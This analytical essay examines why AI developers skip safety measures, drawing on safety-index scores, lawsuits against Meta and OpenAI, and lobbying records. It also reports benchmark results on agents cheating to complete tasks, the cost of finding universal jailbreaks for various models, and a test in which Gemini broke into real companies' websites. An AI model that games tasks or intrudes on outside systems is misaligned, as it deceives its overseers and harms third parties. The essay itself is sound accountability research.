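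**Structural secrecy** is the loss of information between departments without anyone intending to hide it. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which partly melted down in 1979, operators had got used to handling small faults informally, and important information about the plant never reached the people who could have acted on it. In an AI company, the safety team may know about a problem that the people planning the release never hear of. Several safety researchers have said, on leaving frontier developers, that products took priority over safety. This suggests that their concerns had little effect, although they may have been heard.

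Some developers have taken steps against this. OpenAI's employees can read summaries of the Safety Advisory Group's test results and recommendations, subject to confidentiality limits, and Anthropic promises to share its complete risk reports with many of its staff. Kim, however, alleges that his supervisor fired him to prevent a presentation. If that is true, somebody blocked the information from reaching the leaders, and deliberate calculation explains the failure better than drift does.

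**Independent oversight** erodes when a regulator comes to trust the company it is supposed to check. Before two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis on behalf of the American aviation regulator. When the regulator's engineers raised concerns, their managers overruled them. AI developers similarly write their own frameworks, run most of their own tests and decide whether they have passed.

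However, "erosion" is an odd word for this, because frontier AI never had much independent oversight to lose, and in places that oversight is now increasing. Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, and Anthropic has promised a yearly outside review. Anthropic's review will check whether the company followed its procedures, but an organization can pass that kind of check while drifting toward unsafe practices.

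### Drift, learning or choice

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the historical argument. They chose three disasters, so the cases show how normalization works but not how often it leads to disaster. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found similar patterns in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. If the patterns are that common, many organizations must have them for years without a catastrophe. AI developers also differ from NASA because many of their employees talk about this danger, and some publish research on it. Awareness may not stop the drift, but it should make the drift easier to notice.

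A company may also relax a rule because it has learned that the rule was wrong. Barkett and colleagues suggest distinguishing this kind of learning from the normalization of deviance by studying how safety frameworks change over time. They expect a company that is learning to revise its framework in response to new evidence about safety, and to refine or strengthen its thresholds. If a company is normalizing deviance, they expect its revisions to follow competitive events, its language to become more permissive, and its clauses about competitors to become more firmly established.

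The revisions so far fit both descriptions. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite relied on new information about computer security and biological tests as well as on rivals' behavior. Google DeepMind's framework now also covers manipulation, misaligned models and the company's internal use of its models. Meta's now also covers loss of control.

Google DeepMind and Meta have therefore expanded the list of dangers they look for, but like Anthropic, they have retreated from the promise that would burden them most if they found such a danger. These changes are too selective to be explained by unnoticed drift alone. Anthropic, at least, announced its change, argued for it in public and knew critics would object, whereas NASA's managers never realized they had changed their standard.

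Normalization is a better explanation for changes that nobody announces, such as shortening testing by a few days or employees using a model before outside testers have finished. Even in these cases, normalization isn't inevitable. OpenAI, for example, paused its own training after the Hugging Face break-in, which it would not have done if deviance had become fully normal there.

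## What outside safety ratings show, and what they cannot show

Much of the public evidence about missing safety frameworks, small safety teams and unclear authority comes from the AI Safety Index. The index assesses nine companies on the same questions, so it can also offer clues about why safety measures are missing. A measure that every company lacks may need a different explanation from one that only two lack. How reliable these clues are depends on whether the index captures what companies do or only what they disclose.

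### How the institute grades companies

The summer 2026 edition has 37 indicators, each a specific question such as whether a company publishes its whistleblowing policy. They fall into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. The Future of Life Institute collected evidence until June 3, 2026, from company documents, research papers, news reports and safety benchmarks. It also sent the companies a 35-question survey, which five answered.

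Each of the seven reviewers graded only the domains that matched their expertise. They gave each company one grade per domain, and the institute set no weights for the indicators within a domain, so one reviewer could base a grade mostly on the quality of a company's tests and another on who ran them. The institute converted the grades to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, averaged them within each domain, and then averaged the six domains. As a result, the four indicators on existential safety together count as much as the ten on information sharing.

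The winter scores below come from the Future of Life Institute's previous edition, which used evidence up to November 8, 2025.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 | Both times |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 | Both times |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 | Both times |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 | Summer only |
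| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 | Both times |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 | Neither time |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 | Winter only |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 | Neither time |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 | – | No |

The smallest score changes mean almost nothing, because one reviewer could cause them by changing one grade. If five reviewers graded each domain, lowering one grade from B to B− would reduce a company's overall score by 0.01, which is how much Anthropic's fell. Lowering one grade from B to C would account for the drop in OpenAI's score. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed.

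Two of the eight winter reviewers also left the panel before the summer edition, and one new reviewer joined. Of the companies graded both times, all but Meta scored lower in summer, which could reflect stricter reviewers as well as worse conduct. The institute also added two indicators to the current harms domain, on serious incidents and military use. These can explain little of the drop in xAI's score, since xAI already had an F in that domain.

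Even with its old score of 1.10, Meta would have risen from sixth place to fourth, because the companies around it fell.

A steady overall score can also hide large changes. Anthropic's grade rose in four of the six domains and fell in the other two. Its grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B− during the same months that the company dropped its promise to pause. One reviewer thought this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but other parts of the framework, such as outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, presumably mattered more to the other reviewers. Someone who thinks a promise to pause is the most important part of a framework would learn little from the grade.

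### Silence and absence

In both editions, every company that answered the survey ranked above every company that didn't. Between the winter and summer editions, Meta started answering and rose from sixth to fourth, while xAI stopped answering and fell from fourth to seventh.

Answering is itself one of the 37 indicators, but with equal weights, going from the worst possible grade to the best on it would add only about 0.07 to the overall score. Answering could have a much larger indirect effect, because reviewers learn from the answers about practices that a company hasn't published. Companies that take safety seriously may also be more willing to answer questions about it. And the pattern depends on two tiny margins, since Z.ai finished 0.02 ahead of Meta in winter and 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud in summer.

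A company's survey answers can greatly affect its score, as the ratings of whistleblowing policies show. The Future of Life Institute scored each company's policy from 0 to 10 on 29 points, and gave a 0 wherever it had no information. Google has no public policy, but it described its internal one in the survey and averaged 5.6, slightly above the 5.4 for OpenAI's published policy. Z.ai skipped the whistleblowing questions and got 0.0, though it may have a policy it hasn't disclosed.

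The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell whether a company has poor practices or discloses too little about them. It also has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful. Secretive companies may therefore look worse than they are, and companies that exaggerate may look better.

Another concern is that the institute campaigns on the dangers of AI, and one of its reviewers, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, a group that advocates regulation. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. A developer could use every known safety measure and still reasonably refuse to sign. Reviewers also gave Anthropic credit for its positions on AI laws and criticized those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

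This could make the grades harsher and affect some close rankings, but it is unlikely to have created the gap between the top three companies and the rest. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have higher grades than the other six in every domain, including risk assessment, where companies' political positions matter least. The order of the other six changes between domains. Meta is fourth overall, for example, but Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both have better grades on current harms.

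The index is also six months old. It predates Meta's promise to let independent directors review releases, and most of the models it assessed now have more capable successors.

### Other ratings

SaferAI, a nonprofit that specializes in risk management, rates companies' published safety frameworks on how they identify, measure and reduce risks and assign responsibility for them. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence when grading safety frameworks, though the institute's own reviewers do the scoring. Agreement between the two ratings would therefore be weaker confirmation than agreement between two separate investigations. Rating a framework also can't establish whether the company follows it.

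Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, with editions in October 2023 and May 2024, measures how much developers disclose about their models. Relying on disclosure is not a flaw in this index, because disclosure is what it measures. But a high score is not evidence of safety, because a company can disclose careless practices, and a low score may only mean that a careful company is secretive.

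Testing models directly avoids the problem of disclosure. Gray Swan does this for its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which launched on December 1 and has 17 benchmarks. It keeps the test questions private so they don't end up in models' training data. One benchmark uses 25 scenarios to measure reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete a task. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places.

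| Model | Runs in which it cheated | Developer's place in the AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | 2nd |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | 1st |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 8.0% | 3rd |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google DeepMind) | 18.6% | 3rd |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% | 7th |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% | 3rd |

Both ratings rank OpenAI and Anthropic highest and xAI far behind. Z.ai also does badly in both. The ratings differ on Google DeepMind, whose models range from fairly good to worse than Grok, a spread that a single grade for the whole company can't show.

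Gray Swan has a commercial interest in some of the companies it tests. Link (2026), in *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab*, names Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users of Gray Swan's platform, and Anthropic and OpenAI lead the table. This interest could bias the results, but the customers may also have scored well because they used Gray Swan's tools to find and fix weaknesses. That would be a real improvement if it extends beyond the situations Gray Swan tests.

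Even an accurate result is weak evidence of a developer's motives. Customers don't want an agent that pretends to have finished its work, so a company that didn't care about catastrophic risk would still have a good reason to train its models not to cheat.

### The pattern of gaps

Safety scores combine many measures, so a list of what each developer does is more useful for finding out why some measures go unused. The table uses the Future of Life Institute's evidence on the models it assessed in summer.

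| Measure | Companies with public evidence of it |
|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI |
| Tests for help with biological or chemical weapons | The same five |
| Tests of whether the model could automate AI research | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta |
| Funding or mentoring for outside safety researchers | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
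| Public whistleblowing policy | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Human uplift trial on the assessed model | None |

**Uplift trials.** None of the nine companies ran an uplift trial on the model assessed, but some had run or taken part in such trials before, so a single shared cause may not explain the omission. Anthropic ran two with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, one of them with PhD-level experts in virology. Panoplia Laboratories ran a randomized trial of whether AI models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, help novices with laboratory work more than the internet alone does. Google then used preliminary results from that trial to assess a later model.

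For the leading companies, timing is a plausible explanation. Trials often finish after a newer model is out, so an index that covers only one recent model will often include none. The results might also have changed little, because quicker tests had already led Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta to apply strong biological safeguards to the models in the index. A trial could still have revealed a need for even stronger safeguards, but it was unlikely to show that the existing ones were unnecessary.

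This explanation doesn't fit DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral. They reported no tests for biological or chemical risks, not even the sets of written questions that other developers use, which are much cheaper than a trial. Whatever keeps them from running those tests probably also keeps them from running a trial. The lack of trials therefore seems to have at least two causes.

**Whistleblowing policies.** A missing public whistleblowing policy is harder to explain, since expense and race pressure do little to prevent a company from publishing one. Lack of staff to write one is a poor explanation for most of the seven companies that haven't published theirs, because Google, Meta, xAI, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral all say they have a policy or some protections for employees who raise concerns. Disbelief in catastrophic AI risk doesn't explain it either, since these policies also cover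 ordinary misconduct such as fraud.

Publishing a document is inexpensive, so a shortage of money can't explain why a company keeps its policy private, but publication may have other drawbacks for the company. A published policy gives a dismissed employee's lawyer something to quote, and it may encourage more people to report problems that executives would rather keep quiet. The institute also points out that a private policy can hide restrictive terms. In the formula, these drawbacks would be direct costs.

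Inertia may also be a reason. California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 require an anonymous internal channel for reporting serious dangers, but a company can provide one without publishing its full policy. Chinese companies face even less pressure because China has no legal framework for protecting whistleblowers.

Only the five American companies have both a safety framework and tests for biological or chemical risks. An American law, SB 53, may encourage this by requiring large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. But all five had published a framework before the law took effect, so it can't be the original cause. China has no binding national rules that explicitly address these risks, so a Chinese developer can follow national rules without running the tests.

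Nationality also overlaps with other differences between the companies. The four companies without frameworks are all fast followers that publish model weights, and three of them didn't answer the survey. With only nine companies, the index can't separate the effects of law, resources, openness and secrecy. A well-funded European developer with closed weights would be a useful comparison, but the index doesn't include one.

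Some gaps in testing don't follow the ranking. Anthropic and Google DeepMind tested whether their models could manipulate people or help with influence campaigns, while OpenAI reported no such tests for GPT-5.5. OpenAI leads the index on risk assessment and has plenty of skilled evaluators, so neither general disregard for risk nor a lack of staff convincingly explains the gap. It may consider manipulation less important than the dangers it does test for, or doubt that the available tests measure it well. One reviewer complained that companies define dangerous capabilities too narrowly and don't explain how they choose which risks to include. Without that explanation, outsiders can't tell whether anyone at OpenAI decided against testing for manipulation.

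## Inferring a company's real reasons from statements, conduct and leaks

If OpenAI explained why it reported no manipulation tests for GPT-5.5, the explanation would be weak evidence of its real reason. Citing rivals makes a company look responsible but stuck in a bad situation, while admitting indifference would help anyone suing it and might drive away staff. A developer under real race pressure and one that doesn't care about safety therefore both have reason to blame the competition. Anthropic blamed competition when it dropped its promise to pause. It may well have been telling the truth, but its statement is little evidence of that.

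A statement is more credible when it goes against the speaker's interests. Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared, in which careful companies stop and careless ones take over, did not yet exist. There is less reason to doubt this concession because it weakened Anthropic's own argument.

### Ranking the evidence

The table ranks seven kinds of evidence by how much they usually reveal about motives, starting with the best.

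| Evidence | Why it helps | Typical bias |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Acting usually costs more than talking | Different motives can lead to the same act, and outsiders see only some acts |
| Internal documents released in court | Staff wrote them for colleagues, often before the dispute | Each side publishes what suits it and may hold back the rest |
| Leaked documents | Same as above | The leaker chooses them, and they may be drafts or out of date |
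| Lobbying | It shows which rules a company would accept for everyone | Companies bargain, and trade associations hide who wants what |
| Securities filings | Misleading investors is illegal | Lawyers list every conceivable risk and rarely discuss motives |
| Former employees | They saw some decisions being made | They may have a grievance, money at stake or a view of only one team |
| Public statements | They are easy to find and date | The company chooses them to make itself look good |

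The order is a rule of thumb. A clear admission in an interview can be worth more than an ambiguous leaked email. Court papers also vary widely in reliability. A judge's findings come after both sides have presented evidence, but a complaint contains one side's allegations, so Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI belongs with the accounts of former employees.

Securities filings are more useful for ruling out excuses than for revealing motives. SpaceX's filing showed that xAI could afford a safety team but did not explain why it had none. Material that a company keeps private can also change an assessment of it. METR's reviewers thought less of Anthropic's monitoring after seeing examples the company had withheld.

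Public statements come last partly because companies sometimes make false ones. In September 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had willfully lied 26 times about data privacy, hate speech and related matters, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. PBS News' *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever* (2026) reported the penalty for deceiving Facebook users about privacy. The verdict wasn't about AI, but the Future of Life Institute made a similar but milder criticism of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, finding their reassuring messages at odds with their commercial conduct and positions on legislation.

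### Five tests of conduct

A company's conduct is most informative about its reasons when circumstances change. If the company has given its real reason for skipping a safety measure, it should behave differently once that reason disappears.

| Question | Answer that counts against an explanation | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Does the developer adopt the measure when it becomes cheap? | If not, direct cost was probably not the main obstacle | Building it in can still take months |
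| Does it adopt the measure when rivals do? | If not, race pressure was probably not the main obstacle | One careless rival may remain |
| Does it accept a law that requires the measure of everyone? | If not, race pressure is again doubtful | The law may be badly written or contain other rules |
| Does it change its practice when its leaders change? | If not, the old leaders' beliefs were probably not the main obstacle | New laws or products may arrive at the same time |
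| Does its excuse fit all the measures it skips? | If not, something else explains at least some of them | Different measures can have different causes |

These tests are better at ruling explanations out than at confirming them. If a company adds a filter soon after its main rival does, the rival's decision may have eased the competitive pressure, or the rival's filter may have convinced the company that filters work. But a company's stated reason can be true and still fail its test if a second obstacle also blocks the measure.

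### How far one observation should move an outsider

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an outsider thinks direct cost and race pressure are equally likely to be the reason a developer lacks a filter. Every major rival then adopts the filter, and a year later the developer still hasn't. Suppose a developer held back by cost would still lack the filter at that point in 80% of cases, and one held back by race pressure in only 20%, perhaps because it was slow to catch up.

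Bayes' theorem gives the new probability that cost is the explanation:

**(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8**

The same result is easier to see with 200 such developers, 100 held back by cost and 100 of the other kind. After a year, 80 of the first group and 20 of the second still lack the filter, so cost is the reason for 80 of the 100 without one. The result also depends on the starting estimate. An outsider who had given cost only a 20% chance would now give it 50%.

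Now suppose the outsider can't check for the filter and relies on a former employee with a grievance. This person would certainly complain if the filter were missing, but would make the same complaint half the time when it was in place. Of the developers held back by cost, 90 would face the complaint (80 + half of 20). Of those held back by race pressure, 60 would (20 + half of 80). The complaint raises the probability that cost is the reason from 50% to only 60% (90/150). If the employee would complain whatever the company did, the probability would stay at 50%.

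A second former employee with the same bias would raise the figure to 68% if they had reached the same view independently, but would leave it at 60% if they were only repeating the first. No number of witnesses could raise it above 80%, because they can only establish that the filter is missing, and race pressure could also explain a missing filter.

Separate accusations against a company can be less independent than they seem. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general each filed a lawsuit accusing OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) point out in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that all eight have the same lawyers and that large passages of their complaints are identical. The complaints are therefore much weaker evidence of what happened inside OpenAI than eight independent investigations would be.

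A company's stated reason is weak evidence if companies would give it whether or not it was true. If 90% of developers under race pressure would blame their rivals, and 80% of those not under it would too, hearing a company blame its rivals raises the probability that it is under race pressure from 50% to about 53%.

### Meta's chatbots and minors

In early 2024 Meta released AI companions, chatbots that play a character and can keep a user company or flirt. Under its internal chatbot rules, it was "acceptable to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Reuters revealed this in August 2025, in a story carried by Global News. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed those parts after Reuters asked about them. A spokesperson called the passages "erroneous and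 inconsistent with our policies", according to PC Gamer.

Several departments had approved the document, and Senator Markey's office objected in a letter that Meta revised the rules only after Reuters exposed them. Both points count against an error, though one is possible because people can approve a long document without considering every example in it. A shortage of staff or tools is also an unlikely explanation, since Meta removed the passages quickly and deleting them took little more than a decision.

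Messages from 2024 that New Mexico's attorney general obtained for a child safety lawsuit help show who made such decisions. A Reuters report carried by Aaj TV, *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says* (2026), describes them.

| Protection | Who argued for it | Mark Zuckerberg's position, according to the messages |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping adults from creating romantic companions that pose as minors | Meta's heads of child safety policy and global safety | In favor |
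| Blocking sexually explicit conversations with minors | Safety staff | In favor, for "at least younger teens" |
| Stricter limits on sexual topics generally | Not named | Wanted rules "less restrictive than proposed" |
| Parental controls that could turn the chatbots off | Unnamed staff | Against |

The state alleges that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", rejected its safety staff's recommendations. The messages best support this allegation on parental controls. One employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for them, but the leaders of the generative AI team refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision. On the first two protections, the messages suggest that he at least partly agreed with the safety staff, so the evidence does not fully support the headline.

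Zuckerberg wrote none of the documents cited in the filing. Meta accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking" and pointed to the messages in which Zuckerberg supported limits. But the state had earlier complained that Meta refused to hand over all its chatbot records, according to Briefly's *Meta balked at turning over AI chatbot records in lawsuit*. Meta replied that the records were irrelevant and that an earlier court order didn't cover them. Outsiders are therefore seeing what the state selected from the records Meta produced.

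The messages contain only one sign of a principled reason. According to the summary of a February 2024 meeting, Zuckerberg wanted to frame the "narrative" around "general principles of choice and non-censorship". That may describe how Meta would present its decision rather than why it made it. The principle of choice also fits parental controls badly, because an off switch gives families more choice, though it could still fit if Zuckerberg meant the teenagers' own choice.

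Other evidence points to competition. In May 2025, 28 attorneys general wrote to Meta about a Wall Street Journal investigation. Their letter (South Carolina Attorney General, 2025) repeats the newspaper's report that Meta had loosened limits on its chatbots to make them less "boring", despite warnings from staff. It also quotes Zuckerberg: "I missed out on Snapchat and TikTok, I won't miss on this." The remark fits competitive pressure, but the letter quotes it second-hand, and it expresses a general ambition rather than a reason for refusing any one protection.

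It is harder to argue that Meta did not believe in the harm, because it had its own warning signs. NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots* reports that in the company's internal tests, chatbots broke its content policies up to 67% of the time. That figure is the worst result, not the average, and comes from Damon McCoy, an expert witness for the state.

What companies do after a rival adopts a safety measure is mixed evidence of their reasons. OpenAI announced parental controls after a family sued it in August 2025. In January 2026 Meta went further and removed teenagers' access to its AI companions until a new version was ready. Meta may have acted because competitive pressure had eased, but it also faced public anger and a trial the following month.

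A company's response to a legal requirement doesn't clearly reveal its reasons either. Fortune (2026) reported in April that when New Mexico asked for court-ordered changes, Meta objected that the state was ignoring "hundreds of other apps". This is a reasonable complaint from a company under race pressure, since the order would bind only Meta. But Meta also said that the state's demands infringed on parental rights, which is hard to reconcile with its earlier refusal to give parents an off switch.

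The jury in that case had already set a $375 million penalty, $5,000 for each of 75,000 violations, according to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). But the verdict concerned what Meta told young people about its platforms and doesn't establish why anyone rejected parental controls.

The best-supported explanation is that Meta's safety staff saw the problem but lacked the authority to impose their solution. It is less certain why the leaders overruled them. A commercial motive fits the evidence better than a principled one, but the documents don't show how much the leaders were influenced by the direct cost of losing teenage users and how much by the fear of losing them to a rival.

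### The Raine family's lawsuit

The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI that August. In October, their lawyers at Edelson PC filed a *First Amended Complaint* alleging that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards that could have protected him. The complaint quotes three versions of the company's guidelines for the model.

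| Date | What the guidelines asked of ChatGPT | What the family alleges |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm | ChatGPT had to refuse any discussion of suicide |
| May 2024 | Let users feel heard, offer crisis resources, and don't "change or quit the conversation" | OpenAI dropped the refusal to keep users engaged |
| February 2025 | Take "extra care" and try to prevent imminent harm | OpenAI took self-harm off its list of disallowed content |

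OpenAI's wording did change, but the family's reading of the 2022 version seems too broad. A teenager who says he feels suicidal is not obviously asking for content that promotes or depicts self-harm. The later versions also told ChatGPT not to encourage self-harm. So OpenAI may have removed less protection than the complaint alleges, though telling a model never to leave such a conversation is a serious change.

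In its complaint, the family alleges two motives, engagement and competition. On engagement, Jay Edelson, a lawyer for the family, told TIME that relaxing the safeguards was an "intentional decision". On competition, the family alleges that Sam Altman moved the launch of GPT-4o to the day before a Google event, and that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week. Competition could explain hurried testing, but it explains the new instructions less directly, because OpenAI could have written them differently without delaying the launch.

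OpenAI may also have had a more innocent reason, which is that it doubted refusals were effective. A flat refusal can leave someone in crisis with nobody to talk to, and OpenAI may have thought a sympathetic answer and a hotline number would help more. According to the complaint, ChatGPT still flatly refused requests for copyrighted material. This shows that OpenAI was able to build refusals, but not that it had a bad motive for dropping the one for people in crisis, because refusing to reproduce a song doesn't leave anyone in distress without support.

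OpenAI denies responsibility. It argued in court that Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT caused or contributed to the harm, as TechSpot reported, and that he had broken its terms of service. The company counted more than 100 occasions on which ChatGPT urged him to seek help, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen’s Suicide*. It adds in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint quoted selectively from his chats. These replies concern what caused Adam's death and don't explain why OpenAI changed the guidelines.

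OpenAI has made two more revealing statements, both quoted in the complaint. On the day the family sued, it acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. This admission against its own interest suggests that some protection failed without anyone removing it. In October 2025 Altman wrote that restrictions adopted for mental health reasons had made ChatGPT less useful or enjoyable for many users, and that OpenAI could now safely relax them. He denied trying to maximize usage, but he was describing a direct drawback of safeguards that a company without rivals would also face.

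The courts have not settled any of this. A judge combined the Raine case with other lawsuits in January 2026, and in August another judge was still approving the lawyers who would lead the combined cases, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Internal messages about the guidelines, like those from Meta, would be much better evidence of OpenAI's motives than either side's account.

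### OpenAI and state safety bills

OpenAI's lobbying is evidence that doesn't depend on a lawsuit. In 2026 OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would limit when people can sue AI developers over catastrophes. PPC Land describes this as a shift, because until then OpenAI had largely opposed restrictive bills.

A state bill backed by OpenAI covers disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage, including those involving biological or nuclear weapons. *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that a developer would escape liability if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. The bill therefore rewards publishing these reports, a known safety measure, but a developer that published them would be protected even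 if it had been merely careless.

Such a shield lowers L, the loss a developer counts as its own in the formula. The hypothetical developer counted a disaster as a $10 billion loss, which made its safety measure worth $20 million. If lawsuits accounted for $7 billion of that loss and the shield removed them, the measure would be worth only $6 million. That is less than the $8 million direct cost, so the developer would decline the measure even if every rival adopted it.

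OpenAI argued that the bill would help avoid a patchwork of different state rules. Complying with many different laws is costly, which explains why a company would want uniform rules but not why it would want less liability. Race pressure doesn't explain the bill's liability shield either, since a law could bind every developer without reducing liability.

Anthropic, which faces much the same competition, opposed SB 3444 as a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and supported another Illinois bill, SB 3261 (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic also had something to gain, since a reputation for safety is part of what it sells. By August Illinois had enacted a different law, SB 315. A list of new state laws by the law firm Steptoe (2026) includes SB 315 but not SB 3444.

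OpenAI's support for the shield is evidence that liability matters to its decisions and that the company would like less of it. It doesn't show that OpenAI is indifferent to safety, since even a careful company would like to be sued less. It also doesn't contradict OpenAI's later statement that democratic governments must set the rules for AI, because a government can set rules and also limit lawsuits.

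## Which cause weighs most at which developer

A company can skip different measures for different reasons, so each verdict in the table concerns one important gap. No verdict warrants high confidence, because that would require internal records of the decision. Medium confidence means the company's conduct fits the verdict better than it fits the rival explanation, and low confidence means it fits both about equally well.

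| Developer | Measure skipped | Likeliest dominant cause | Best rival explanation | Confidence | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Promise to pause alone if protections aren't ready | Race pressure | Doubt that a lone pause would help | Medium | Anthropic resists a slowdown that would also bind its rivals |
| OpenAI | Long testing before release | Race pressure | Capacity gap: drift through many small cuts | Medium | Rivals start testing for longer and OpenAI doesn't |
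| Google DeepMind | Strong safeguards on Gemini 3.1 Pro outside biology | Capacity gap: weak internal authority | Disbelief that this model was dangerous enough | Low | Gemini 4 passes the same test with no change in who approves releases |
| Meta | Parental controls on AI companions, until 2026 | Direct cost: losing teenage users | Race pressure | Low | Messages show leaders citing rivals when they refused |
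| xAI (part of SpaceX since February 2026) | Strong safeguards on Grok 4.5 outside biology | Capacity gap: too few safety staff | Ideological objection to "censorship" | Medium | The safety staff grows and Grok stays easy to break |
| Mistral | Tests for help with biological or chemical weapons | Disbelief | Capacity gap: too few specialists | Medium | Mistral advertises testing jobs and can't fill them |
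| DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai | The same tests | Direct cost, with no legal penalty for skipping them | The companies run the tests but don't publish them | Low | Beijing requires the tests and the companies still don't run them |

Looking at a different safety measure could change which cause appears to weigh most at the same company. For example, direct cost explains OpenAI's unreleased text watermark at least as well as race pressure does.

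### Google's weak safeguards

Google is the hardest case to explain. It has plenty of money and a long record of safety research, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said he would support a pause. Yet Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the two weak models in FAR.AI's July comparison. FAR.AI looked for universal jailbreaks, reusable attacks that get a model to help with more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, finding one cost under $300 for Gemini and as little as $24 for xAI's Grok 4.5. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that an attacker using its tools would have to spend more than $14,000 to find one.

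The comparison is a little unfair to Google, because its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) dates from February and Fable 5 came out in June. But FAR.AI also tested the older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and both withstood the attacks. Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told WIRED that the results weren't a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety because some jailbreaks are more severe than others. That is true, but FAR.AI used the same definition for every model. To dismiss the result, Google would have to show that most of the 249 Gemini jailbreaks were mild.

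In Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, discusses how Gemini's safeguards did much better on biology than on chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons or explosives. Google therefore knew how to build strong safeguards but hadn't applied them everywhere. Gleave offers some innocent reasons. Developers started with biology because their voluntary commitments focused on it, and safeguards take about a year to get ready for use. Dangerous chemistry is also harder to separate from ordinary industrial chemistry. But Anthropic and OpenAI had the same difficulties, and their models held up.

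Google may have judged that this particular model didn't need more protection. Its safety framework centers on Critical Capability Levels, at which Google says a model without protections may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports that the model had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level. If that is why Google held back, the cause was disbelief about the danger of one model rather than of AI in general. In April Google DeepMind added "Tracked Capability Levels", which trigger an assessment and protections before a model reaches a critical level, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. This suggests that Google had noticed a gap in its earlier rules.

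A threshold for catastrophe doesn't explain some of Google's other lapses. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* found that Gemini 3 Pro almost never refused to argue for harmful positions, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted it less than 10% of the time. Google had reduced this behavior in Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it returned in Gemini 3 Pro. Google also released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the safety report it had promised (Fortune, 2025).

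Google was also slow to report an incident. In May 2026, in a test run by the security firm Irregular, Gemini guessed its way into the websites of three real companies. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had also broken into outside systems in Irregular's tests. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Irregular told the developers in late July and that Google was the last of the four to go public, in September. According to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026), Google's reason was that the episode wasn't misalignment, since Gemini had thought the websites were part of the test and had stopped each time. Stopping was the right behavior, but it's a poor reason for delaying the report, because a reporting rule that covered only misalignment would leave out every break-in by a model that was confused.

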